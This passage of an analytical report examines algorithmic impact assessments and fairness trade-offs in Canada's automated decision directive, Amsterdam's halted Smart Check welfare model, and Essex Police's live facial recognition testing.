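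Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes live. Many questions are first answered with what the department will do and later with what it has done. This improves on the one-off assessments described earlier because a department has to check its promises against the system it built.

The weights are harder to defend. Data questions carry more points than questions about impact on people. A system with the worst possible answer to every impact question, and no points anywhere else, would score 31% and be placed at level II. A real system would score points in other areas too, but the example shows that no answer, however severe, can set the level by itself. An irreversible harm to someone's health adds points to the total, as does using several sources of data.

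The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But it can understate the risk on risk questions, where a department that never investigated how long a wrongful refusal affects people gets the same score as one that found the effects to be brief.

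### What each level requires

The main duties below are from the April 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. A deputy head is the most senior official in a department.

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | One outside expert or a journal article | Same as level II | Two outside experts or a journal article |
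| Notice to the public | None | Plain-language notice | Notice, plus published details of how the system works | Same as level III |
| Human involvement | Not required | Not required | A human makes the final decision | Same as level III |
| Staff training | None | Written documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

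From level II up, departments must also analyse how the system could affect people differently according to gender, disability and other characteristics. At every level, they must publish an explanation of common results. At higher levels, they must also explain to anyone refused a benefit or service how their own case was decided, though the Secretariat's 2024 papers are inconsistent about whether this duty begins at level II or III.

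The government amended the directive in June 2025. The draft for that revision, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the requirement for a human final decision and the existing approvals at levels III and IV. It added a notice requirement at level I and made an assistant deputy minister responsible for approving systems at levels I and II. It also stopped accepting a journal article as a substitute for peer review, because a journal's review is unlikely to cover the ethics as well as the technology.

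### How good mitigation can remove a safeguard

Suppose a department builds software that assesses applications for a disability benefit. The system scores 98 of the 169 risk points, or 58%, which is level III. It also scores 62 of the 77 mitigation points, just enough for the deduction. The risk score falls to 83.3 points, or 49.3%, which moves the system down to level II.

Under the 2023 text, most importantly, a human then no longer has to make the final decision. The deputy head also doesn't have to approve the system, staff don't have to take courses, and the department doesn't have to publish the extra details of how the system works. The 2024 draft would have required much of that information at every level. The 2023 text still requires peer review and the analysis of different groups.

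If the department had earned 61 mitigation points, the system would have stayed at level III. Unless another law prevents it, a single point can therefore determine whether software may refuse a disabled person's application without human involvement.

The deduction is reasonable in that safeguards reduce risk, and rewarding departments for them encourages their use. But departments get the same deduction even if their safeguards don't address the system's main danger. Strong privacy protection, for example, helps lower the score of a system whose worst fault is refusing the wrong people. Consultation is worth only 10 of the 77 points, so a department that consulted nobody could still earn 67, or 87%, and qualify. It would be safer to let mitigation reduce the paperwork but use only the raw score to determine who makes the final decision.

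The deduction can also move a system from level IV to level III, as when a raw score of 85% falls to 72%. The head of the department that wants to use the system can then approve it, without going to the Treasury Board. This removes the only approval from outside the department.

### The visa triage assessment

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), the federal immigration department, uses software to sort visitor visa applications from abroad by complexity. For routine cases, the software can automatically decide that an applicant is eligible. An officer then checks for other grounds to keep the applicant out, such as security, and makes the final decision. IRCC (2022) said, when it announced the software's extension to all overseas applications, that the software never refuses anyone or recommends a refusal.

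In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined the published assessment, which puts the system at level II and rates its impact on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". The department's reasons are that the software only sorts applications, automates only positive findings, and follows immigration law. Only nine of the 65 risk questions asked for a written explanation, so readers learn little about how the software defines complexity or what happens to people it does not fast-track. The assessment mentions bias tests, audit trails and a log of cases where officers overrode the system, but repeatedly notes that many of these materials are not public, so outsiders cannot check whether the department deserved its mitigation points.

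Das and colleagues compared the assessment with discussions among applicants on Reddit. In one post, a pregnant woman whose family had already been refused visas wanted her parents with her for the birth, but feared that another refusal would hurt their chances later. Others tried to estimate their wait by comparing their cases with strangers'. Das and colleagues conclude that waiting is a serious harm that the assessment does not adequately capture.

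This evidence is limited because only about 5% of the 3,227 posts were in groups about visitor visas, people with bad experiences may post more, and nothing in the posts shows that the software caused a delay. Sorting could shorten everyone's wait by freeing officers from routine files. The department could publish waiting times for each group of applications so that the effect can be measured, but the questionnaire does not require it to.

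The wording of the questions contributes to the gap. The impact section in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) covers rights, equality, dignity, privacy, autonomy, health, income and the environment, but has no question about delay. Delay is listed elsewhere as a possible consequence of *not* deploying the system. The other consequences listed there are also all bad, such as higher costs, lower quality and missed targets, so a department that thinks people would be no worse off without the system has to write that under "Other".

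The 2025 wording adds useful questions. Departments must say whether any group will suffer the most from the system, whether it should not be applied to some groups, and what would happen to people it wrongly includes or overlooks. The last question fits visa triage well, because software that mistakes a straightforward application for a complex one has overlooked the applicant.

### Who fills in the form, and what changes

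The published forms do not always identify the people who answered the questions. For software that sorts work permit applications, IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) lists the respondent as "Various Stakeholders at IRCC" and the job title as "N/A", so there is no named person to question about a rating. The 2025 form asks for the name of the responsible assistant deputy minister and the teams that helped with the answers.

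It is hard to find any change that the visa assessment caused. According to IRCC's *Privacy Impact Assessment Summary*, the department began sorting applications from China in a 2018 pilot, before the directive existed. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* record includes a 2018 peer review by the National Research Council, a federal research agency, and notes that the review does not cover everything in the later directive. The department published the assessment on 21 January 2022 and announced the extension to all overseas applications three days later. Officials must have started the form earlier, but the public saw it too late to influence the decision.

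The peer review did lead to a recorded design choice. The reviewers praised the department's *decision tree*, a model that sorts cases through a series of simple tests, but also suggested trying more complex models. The department kept the decision tree because the alternatives would be harder to explain. This was a sensible reason, but the choice left the system unchanged.

Systems at the lowest level face even fewer requirements. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps manage employment insurance files lists a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. The system is at level I, so it needed no peer review, public notice or analysis of different groups. A mitigation score of 29 would be 38% of today's maximum, but the only consequence of a low score is that the department does not get the deduction.

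### Exemptions and compliance

The directive applies to about 97 federal institutions. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists several large gaps:

- The Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes, is outside it because of the agency's own founding law.
- The Canadian Armed Forces are outside it, though the Department of National Defence is not.
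- National security systems are exempt, but the government encourages departments to follow as many of the rules as they safely can.
- Systems from before April 2020 are exempt until someone significantly modifies them.

Departments can also request exceptions from a central review board. But under the guide, a small pilot counts if it affects real people, and a system counts even if an officer makes the final decision.

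A long dispute over another immigration tool shows why the directive's scope matters. Since 2018, IRCC has used Chinook, a Microsoft Excel-based tool that condenses visa files so that officers can decide faster. Lawyers complained that the resulting refusals were generic and took too little account of applicants' evidence. The department replied that Chinook is not AI and makes no decisions. Neither point would exempt Chinook under the guide, because the directive also covers simple software, including tools that summarise a client's information for an officer. The tool's age is a better argument for exempting it, but a significant modification since 2020 would bring it under the directive.

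Nobody has published a thorough count of departments that comply, publish late or fail to publish. IRCC's *CIMM* (2023), a reply to a parliamentary question, records that the immigration department had published seven assessments by December 2023. Knowing whether seven was enough would require a list of every system that should have had an assessment.

The government released a federal AI Register in November 2025, but it is not that list. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) counted 409 systems in 42 departments and agencies, 86% of them for internal use. They argue that the register describes the technology but leaves out the human judgement and uncertainty involved in using it. The register is also limited as a check on compliance. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, officials assembled it from existing records, including the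 published assessments. A system that nobody documented could therefore be missing from both the register and the assessments.

The government's reviews suggest that its oversight was weak. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) aimed partly to "increase and verify" compliance. It proposed that an assistant deputy minister approve each assessment and send the Secretariat a signed summary of how it meets the directive before the system goes live. The Secretariat would publish an annual overview. The 2023 directive had no such reporting duty, so the Secretariat could not count on departments to tell it whether they were complying.

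Some revisions have tightened the rules. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the 2023 amendments extended the directive to the government's internal services, such as hiring, and required departments to publish the assessment and the peer review findings before launch. The government says the 2025 amendments strengthened transparency, testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials. Older systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply, according to *SCITUS* (2026), a proposed framework for managing AI risk in Canada.

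### Can the score stop a system?

No score rules out deployment. A department could use a system that scored 100% if the Treasury Board approved and a human made the final decisions. Levels III and IV rule out full automation and let senior decision-makers refuse the system. The directive doesn't specify when a department must stop using a system already in operation, although the Treasury Board can impose consequences on departments that break the rules.

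The fourth review proposed a list of unacceptable uses that would be banned whatever their score, including emotion recognition, scoring people on their social behaviour, and police action based only on a predicted probability of crime. The Secretariat planned to put these bans in a separate directive and asked for comments on the approach. The government's summary of the June 2025 amendments does not mention the bans.

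The review also proposed asking departments whether a system's effectiveness in meeting people's needs outweighed its potential impacts. This question came closest of all to asking whether the system should exist. The impact section of the 2025 questionnaire omits it, but departments must still describe the trade-offs they considered and say whether they looked at non-automated alternatives.

Neither the fourth review nor the public record of the visa system describes a case where a department stopped or redesigned a system because of its assessment. This is weak evidence that it never happens, because departments have to publish the final assessment only for systems that go into use. A team that abandoned a project during design because of a high score would not have to publish anything. The Secretariat could fill this gap in the record by asking departments to publish a short notice whenever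 they abandon a project after its first assessment.

The 2024 draft would also require departments to record complaints, unexpected impacts and cases where staff overrode the system, and to use these findings to take corrective action. These records would give officials the evidence they need to halt a system after launch. But the draft sets no number of complaints or overrides that would require a halt, and the department that runs the system would still make the decision.

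## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model, stopped after a pilot

In November 2023, Amsterdam stopped testing Smart Check (*Slimme Check*), a model that chose which welfare applications city staff should investigate. The model had passed several legal and ethical assessments before officials tried it on real applicants. The city gave journalists the code, documents and many of the test results, so outsiders can follow the decision much more closely than they can with Canada's visa software. The fullest account is Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republished investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*.

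The city was reacting to a national scandal. The Dutch government had used an algorithm to build risk profiles of parents who claimed childcare benefits. Over six years, officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The accusations put families in debt and pushed some into poverty, and the government resigned in 2021. A court in The Hague had also stopped SyRI, another system for detecting welfare fraud. According to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025), the judges ruled in February 2020 that the law behind SyRI did not fairly balance fraud detection against privacy.

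### How the model chose applications

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators. The investigators can request bank records, summon the applicant to city hall or visit their home unannounced, and payments may be late in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser at the city.

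In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted to run fewer investigations and find real errors in a larger share of them. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the main aim was to keep people out of debt, because recipients have to pay back any money they were not entitled to. The city projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

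Smart Check was an *explainable boosting machine*, a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each input, so staff can see what raised a score. It had 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly. Applications that scored above 0.56 went for further investigation.

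The model learned from 3,400 past investigations, which caused two problems. City staff had decided which cases deserved investigation, and the city admitted that these labels were partly subjective, so the model could learn the staff's prejudices. The cases were also unrepresentative of ordinary applications. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* notes that more than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people.

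### The safeguards

The city assessed the model's effects on data protection and human rights, and completed a separate impact assessment for AI. It also consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved the project.

Staff remained involved in every case. *Researchworthiness*, the Algorithm Register's public entry for Smart Check, describes a procedure in which one employee checked whether a flagged application needed investigating, a second investigated it and a third made the final decision. The city trained staff not to trust the model too much.

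The Participation Council was the only body the city consulted that spoke for welfare recipients. It had up to 15 members, who were recipients or represented interest groups. City employees presented the plan to them in autumn 2021 and met with them twice more. In March 2022, the Council wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued".

The Council had three main objections, according to the City of Amsterdam's overview of the project. It said that treating age as a sign of possible fraud was discriminatory, and that processing so much personal data to find irregular applications was disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It also objected that the city was using algorithms on its citizens' data without transparency or democratic control. The city removed age and some other inputs and went on building the model.

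### Bias in the first version

In May 2022, the city's analysts ran the first version of the model on applications from the previous year. Investigators then rechecked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The analysts also tested the caseworkers for bias, which organisations rarely do before they automate a task. The table shows whom each process, including the later pilot, was more likely to flag wrongly.

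| Process | By nationality | By gender |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch nationals | Women |
| First version of the model | Non-Dutch applicants, by 30%; non-Western applicants, almost twice as often as Western ones | Men, by 14% |
| Model after correction | Western and non-Western applicants almost equal | The city did not try to correct this |
| Live pilot | Dutch nationals | Women, by 22% |

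The team corrected the nationality bias by *reweighting* the training data, or making some past cases count more than others. Amsterdam's analysts gave less weight to non-Western applicants with errors and more to those without, and did the reverse for Western applicants. For example, if 60 of 100 past cases from one group involved real errors, counting each of those as five-sixths of a case and each of the other 40 as one and a quarter would give both sets a total weight of 50. The model is then less likely to associate that group's characteristics with errors.

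The correction worked in testing. The model also seemed to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers, and the project went ahead.

But Lighthouse Reports found that the first version had wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that the reweighting meant to correct bias had widened this gap. A city spokesperson said the bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children. The city had reason to check, because an older scoring system it had used, the Fraud Scorecard, counted parenthood as a risk factor.

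Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, had warned officials in writing that equal treatment of migrants overall would not guarantee equal treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in particular postcodes, and that such biases would be hard to detect.

### Why one repair can undo another

Lighthouse Reports published error rates for the first version, split by nationality. Applied to 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, they give roughly these numbers:

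| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Needed investigation | 470 | 597 |
| Did not need investigation | 530 | 403 |
| Correctly flagged | 209 | 353 |
| Wrongly flagged | 137 | 177 |

There are several reasonable ways to compare the wrong flags.

| Measure | Question | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive share | Of everyone in the group, how many did the model wrongly flag? | 14% | 18% |
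| False positive rate | Of those who did not need investigation, how many did it flag? | 26% | 44% |
| False discovery rate | Of those it flagged, how many did not need investigation? | 40% | 33% |

The first two measures show bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the third shows bias against Dutch ones.

The city chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It thought the false discovery rate focused too narrowly on the model's efficiency. *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), the city's guide for its developers, includes a decision tree that can lead to the same choice. One branch leads to comparing wrong flags with group size if the model's mistakes are the main concern, its interventions can hurt people, and the team cares about everyone in each group. But that branch is only for teams that trust the labels in their data, and Amsterdam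 had admitted that its labels were partly subjective.

If the team improved the model until it wrongly flagged only 137 of the 1,000 non-Dutch applicants and still correctly flagged 353, the false positive share would be equal in both groups. The model would then be fair by the city's measure. But the false discovery rate for non-Dutch applicants would fall to 28% (137 of 490) while the Dutch rate stayed at 40%, widening the gap between them from about 6 percentage points to 12.

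The false positive rate is also still higher for non-Dutch applicants. Of the 403 non-Dutch applicants who did not need investigation, the model now wrongly flags 137, or 34%, compared with 26% of the equivalent Dutch applicants.

The team could also make the false discovery rates equal by cutting the correct flags in the non-Dutch group from 353 to 209. The model would then miss 65% of the non-Dutch applications that needed investigation, compared with 56% of the Dutch ones. Dutch applicants with errors could fairly complain that they were more likely to be flagged than non-Dutch applicants with errors.

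Reweighting Amsterdam's model narrowed the gap in wrong flags between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants but substantially widened the gap in the false discovery rate. When groups need investigation at different rates, as they seem to here (47% and 60%), an imperfect model cannot be equal on every measure. Lighthouse Reports calls this kind of trade-off mathematically guaranteed, which is slightly too strong, because a model that makes fewer mistakes of every kind can narrow several gaps at once, and a perfect model would have none.

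Even the 47% and 60% are uncertain because they depend on city staff's judgement. If investigators were stricter with non-Dutch applicants, some of the 597 did not need investigation, and the model wrongly flagged more of them than any of these measures shows.

### The live pilot

The pilot ran in the spring and summer of 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. This time, a flag could lead to a real investigation. The city wanted to know whether the model was free of bias and whether it detected problem applications better than caseworkers did.

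The model was meant to flag fewer applications than caseworkers had and to choose them more accurately. According to the journalists, it flagged more and was no better at picking the ones that deserved to be flagged. Its bias had also reversed and was now against women and Dutch nationals.

The City of Amsterdam's overview of the project is more favourable: the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists' version has better support, because Lighthouse Reports published the underlying counts and the city's overview has no figures. But city staff ran the tests behind those counts for Lighthouse, because privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records. The city also could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

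The two journalistic accounts also differ on how the pilot was run. According to the Pulitzer Center article, a human reviewed each application alongside the model. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the old process during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two on the same applicants. If Lighthouse is right, the comparison with caseworkers depends on results from an earlier period, when the applicants may have been different.

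Lighthouse thinks the city could probably have fixed the excess of flags easily by raising the model's threshold of 0.56. That threshold was too low for ordinary applicants because the model was trained on cases in which more than half deserved investigation. The reversed bias is harder to explain.

Chance may explain part of the gender gap. Suppose the pilot assessed equal numbers of men and women and wrongly flagged 100 people. A 22% difference would mean about 55 women and 45 men. Even if the model treated both sexes identically, a gap at least that large, in either direction, would appear in more than a third of such pilots. With 400 wrong flags, the same percentage difference would be much stronger evidence of bias. It may therefore be fair to call the gender result "inconclusive", but an inconclusive test is a poor basis for extending the model to the whole city.

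### Whether to score applicants at all

Officials treated bias as a fault they could find and fix. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, was encouraged that the reweighted model had passed its tests, and he valued the scientific approach of trying the system to see if it worked. The tests had also revealed bias among caseworkers, which nobody had been correcting. If a model could treat people more equally than the staff did, refusing to use it would leave some applicants worse off.

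The Participation Council questioned whether the city should score welfare applicants at all. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, had wanted to know whether the system would help or hurt her. It would probably have done neither for most applicants. If 3% of the pilot's 1,600 applications were fraudulent, the city scored more than 1,550 other applicants to find about 48. Honest mistakes can also lead to debt, so the model might have helped more than 48 people. But an investigation, in which the investigator can search bank records, is a harsh way to correct a badly completed form.

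De Koning thought the Council would never have supported Smart Check because its members were too emotional about the benefits system and afraid of another scandal. That may be true of some members, but the proportionality objection does not depend on emotion, and removing age from the model did not address it.

The Council also did not claim that caseworkers were fair. When the journalists asked van der Vliet about discrimination in the existing system, she said the Council had always known about it. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with rising living costs, burdensome paperwork and its own distrust of recipients. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

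*The Fairness Handbook* includes a version of the Council's question. It warns developers about the "solutionist trap", the habit of overestimating what technology can solve, and tells them to ask which other solutions exist and why they should use AI. But these questions are mainly about whether a model would be effective, and the handbook leaves the answers to the team that wants to build it, in consultation with others.

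### What the consultation could change

Article 47 of the Participation Act, the Dutch national welfare law, requires each municipality to let welfare recipients or their representatives give early advice on policy proposals. In Amsterdam, the Council received its first presentation on the model about two years after design work began. The Council changed the model's inputs but had no power to stop the project.

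The city now presents Smart Check as a useful example of participation. Its *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* credits the Council with "valuable input on the design and use" of the algorithm, although the Council had advised the city to abandon it. The same guidelines require officials to be clear from the start about what participants can influence. By that standard, the city should have told the Council at the first meeting that it could influence how the model worked but not whether the city tested it.

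The Participation Council no longer exists, and its successor has similar limits. Under the City of Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025), the local law that created the new council, the city's executive appoints the members and must explicitly weigh any advice that arrives on time, but it may decide otherwise. The new council has six weeks to answer a request for advice and can take four more, whereas the old one was involved with Smart Check for about six months before it told the city to stop. Members of the old council cannot join the new one, which the city says gives other people a turn. An October 2025 amendment, the City of Amsterdam's *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet* (2025), reserves at least six of up to twelve seats for welfare recipients or representatives of their organisations.

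### Who stopped it, and why

In early November 2023, de Zwart formally recommended that the city stop using Smart Check. He argued that the model would inevitably risk automating unequal treatment. He also argued that the city had not shown it to be useful enough to justify that risk, and the pilot had made this argument much stronger.

Later that month, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council that he had decided to stop the pilot because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. De Koning and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. Groot Wassink later said he would have struggled to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias, and that other parties would have "rightly criticized" him for it. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* also describes growing political pressure. The following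 April, after a technical briefing, the city council agreed not to extend the pilot or develop the model further.

The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, though it cautioned that the work of in-house staff was hard to count. If the projected savings of €2.4 million a year had been real, the model would have paid for itself in less than three months.

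The city was not rejecting algorithms in general. In a letter that October, the City of Amsterdam (2023) had argued that giving them up completely was neither possible nor desirable, and mentioned the cars that scan number plates to check for paid parking. But in 2025, Bodaar said the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again.

### Did the assessment work?

The live test worked fairly well. The city limited its length, chose in advance what to measure and examined the results for bias. A politician outside the project team made the final decision, overruling people who wanted to continue. Most of the companies and departments in earlier sections had no such arrangement on record. Stopping after 1,600 applications also limited how many people faced needless investigations.

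Three reviewers approved the model before the pilot, in which it performed no better than the caseworkers. According to the public register entry, the model was more effective than staff and treated people more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics, but the pilot supported neither claim. If the city had relied on paperwork and laboratory tests alone, it would probably have put Smart Check into general use.

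The stop condition was also badly specified. Nobody can be *certain* that a model does not discriminate, especially after a small pilot, and the caseworkers would have failed the same test. The team would have known what it had to achieve if it had set a numerical limit on the gap between groups before the pilot, with a minimum number of cases.

A better limit would not have resolved the Participation Council's objection to scoring applicants. If the pilot had shown fewer investigations and no measurable bias, the city would very likely have continued, and the Council's objection would have been just as strong. The city and the Council had different reasons for wanting the model stopped, so the halt does not show that the city accepted the Council's argument.

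Politicians needed to settle that argument before anyone built the model. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, learned about Smart Check only in March 2023, after years of development and shortly before the pilot. She felt that officials were informing the council rather than asking it to vote. A 2019 vote on whether to profile applicants might have gone either way, but it would have cost almost nothing and let elected members compare the model with simpler forms, more staff or a search for people missing out on benefits.

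After the halt, caseworkers went back to choosing which applications to investigate. The city's analysis had found that caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, as the model had in the pilot. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that returning to caseworkers was also a decision, with its own biases. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

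## Essex Police's pause of live facial recognition

In August 2025, Essex Police, the force for a county east of London, stopped using cameras that search crowds for wanted people, then resumed the following April. Unlike Amsterdam, which permanently abandoned its welfare model, Essex restarted its system, so the main question in this case is what evidence justified that decision. The force published most of the relevant documents, and some of them contradict each other.

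### How the cameras work

In *live facial recognition*, cameras film a public place while software compares each passing face with a *watchlist*, a set of photographs of people the police want to find. Essex Police mounts its cameras on vans and uses software from the Israeli company Corsight. Officers draw up a new watchlist for each deployment, usually of about 2,000 people. The list can include suspects, people wanted by a court, people whose bail conditions or court orders ban them from the area, and missing people at risk.

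The software gives each comparison a similarity score from 1 to 100, and a score at or above the *threshold*, which Essex sets at 55, triggers an alert. An operator then compares the two pictures, and an officer may approach the person. If nobody on the watchlist matches, the software deletes the face data in under a second, according to Essex Police, though the force keeps the ordinary video for up to 31 days.

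Essex Police (2026) measures accuracy with two rates. The *true positive identification rate* is the share of passing watchlist members whom the software correctly flags. If ten pass and it flags nine, the rate is 90%. The *false positive identification rate* is the share of people not on the watchlist who trigger an alert. National police guidance suggests keeping this rate below 1 in 1,000.

Even a low false positive rate can affect many people in a crowd. In *Equality impact assessment*, Detective Superintendent Jennings (2026) describes a deployment in Southend in October 2024, when the software scanned 39,401 faces. At the national limit for false positives, it could have wrongly flagged 39 people. It produced five alerts, one of them false. Officers later reran the video with a lower threshold of 40 and got nine alerts. The four extra alerts appeared to be genuine, so the software had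 probably missed four wanted people at the original threshold.

### Borrowed evidence in the first assessment

British public bodies have a legal duty to consider how their policies could affect people of different races, sexes and ages, among other characteristics. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had broken this duty when it used facial recognition. The court said that public bodies must make reasonable enquiries about effects they do not yet know about. Essex Police recorded its enquiries in an *equality impact assessment*, which the campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained through a freedom of information request.

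Computer Weekly's *Essex Police discloses ‘incoherent’ facial recognition assessment*, published in May 2025, found two main faults, the first of which concerned the threshold. The force had written that it would use "0.6 or above" because false positives were equally common in all groups at that level. But this figure came from a test of an algorithm that another company, NEC, had made for other police forces. Each algorithm has its own scoring, so a threshold that is fair for one may be unfair for another. Essex was also using 0.55, below the level its own assessment had called fair.

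The second fault was reliance on the supplier. Corsight claimed that its algorithm had the smallest bias of any tested by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), with a difference of only 0.0006 in false match rate between groups. The difference is small mainly because all the error rates were small. By Corsight's figures, the false match rate was 0.0005 for white women and 0.0011 for Black women, more than twice as high. Computer Weekly could not find support for the claim in NIST's public data, where at least 21 algorithms did better than Corsight's on another measure of bias.

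The NIST figure also came from a different task. It measured how often software wrongly matches one face with one photograph, as at a passport gate. Someone who walks past a camera with a 2,000-person watchlist has 2,000 chances of a false match. At a rate of 0.0011 per comparison, the system would make about two false matches for every passer-by. A street system therefore needs a much stricter match threshold, and its bias at that threshold could be larger or smaller.

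Karen Yeung, a professor of law and computer science at Birmingham, called the assessment "clearly inadequate". The force replied that its contract required the supplier to ensure sufficient testing, that Cambridge researchers were already evaluating the system, and that the system had produced one false positive from 1.7 million faces. Before the launch, the force had tried the software on officers of different ages and ethnicities. But by January 2025, five months into live use, it had not run or commissioned any formal, detailed test.

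### Two tests of the same software

In February 2025, Cambridge researchers sent 188 actors past Essex Police's cameras in Chelmsford. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that the software correctly identified 50.7% of the people on the watchlist at a threshold of 55. The software correctly identified men more often than women, and Black participants significantly more often than others. Jennings puts the gap between Black and white participants at about 10 percentage points.

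False matches were rare, but Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that four of the six people misidentified were Black, compared with a quarter of the participants. The researchers thought chance alone was unlikely to explain this. If each misidentified person had a one-in-four chance of being Black, four or more out of six would happen about 4% of the time. This is a reason to investigate, though six people are too few to measure a bias.

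Jennings nevertheless summarises the Cambridge results as showing no disparity in incorrect identifications. His summary concerns threshold 55, so it could be accurate if most of the six false matches came from lower settings. He does not mention the six people or explain the difference.

The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, ran the other test. Its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tested the software on video from London and Cardiff, where 401 actors, extras and police cadets had walked through real crowds in 2022. At threshold 55, the software identified 89% of the watchlist members. The laboratory estimated a false positive rate of 0.017%, or 1 in 5,700, for a watchlist of 18,000 photographs, and 1 in 57,000 for a watchlist of 1,800, which is close to the size Essex uses.

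The laboratory calculated these rates from a test with 180,000 photographs, which produced more errors to study. The table shows results from that test.

| Threshold | Watchlist members identified | Black men identified | White men identified | False positive rate, Black people | False positive rate, white people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 94% | 97% | 92% | 3.52% | 0.12% |
| 50 | 92% | 96% | 89% | 1.71% | 0% |
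| 55 | 89% | 94% | 86% | 0.54% | 0% |
| 60 | 87% | 92% | 83% | 0.18% | 0% |
| 63 | 83% | 87% | 80% | 0% | 0% |

At 55, the laboratory found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups in either rate and judged the software equitable.

### How both results can stand

The laboratory's conditions were easier. The walks took place in bright summer weather, and staff asked participants not to look down at their phones. Staff also used good custody-style photographs taken the same day, whereas the photographs in ordinary police use may be years old. The 89% result is probably close to the best the software can do, and the Cambridge figure is likely a better guide to an Essex street in winter. The laboratory's own identification rate ranged from 84% to 93%, depending on the place and day.

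The two studies agree more about ethnicity than their headline findings suggest, because both found that the software identified Black men best. The laboratory's gap of 8 percentage points between Black and white men is close to the 10 points between Black and white participants in the Cambridge test. The laboratory's result was "not significant", which means only that it could not rule out chance. If the software were equally accurate for all six groups of men and women, differences as large as those the laboratory found would still appear about 15% of the time. Part of the laboratory's gap may also come from the location, since more Black participants attended on the day with the best results.

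The laboratory's evidence on false positives is much weaker. At threshold 55 there were seven false alerts, involving three people: a Black woman, a Black man and an Asian man. The laboratory acknowledges that this is too few to reveal a difference between groups. At threshold 50 there were 21 false alerts involving ten people, none of them white, and the difference between groups was significant. The result at 55 is good evidence that false alerts are rare, but not that they are equally common across groups.

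Essex Police recorded four false positives from almost 2.6 million faces, while the laboratory's estimate for a short watchlist would predict about 45. The force's count may be lower partly because most Essex residents are white, and no white participant triggered a false alert at a threshold of 55 in the laboratory. The false-positive rate could therefore still be higher for Black residents despite the low total.

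### Why more correct matches can be unfair

Suppose 1,000 Black people and 1,000 white people wanted for the same offences walk past the cameras. With a gap like the one in the Cambridge test, the software might correctly identify 550 of the Black people and 450 of the white people. No wanted person has a right to escape, but a white suspect has a better chance of escaping than a Black suspect accused of the same offence. Victims of the 550 white suspects the software misses also have reason to complain.

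The arrests would then suggest that Black people made up 55% of the offenders, when they were only half of the wanted people. If the police used those arrests to choose future locations or watchlists, the gap could grow.

The National Physical Laboratory considers false alerts worse for the person involved than missed identifications, which is reasonable, because a false alert can lead an officer to stop someone the police were not looking for. As with Amsterdam's welfare model, whether people judge the system fair depends partly on which type of error they compare. A complete assessment would also need the ethnic make-up of the watchlists, which the force does not normally record. Even unbiased software can burden marginalised communities more if police use it mainly where those communities live, as *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026)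 points out.

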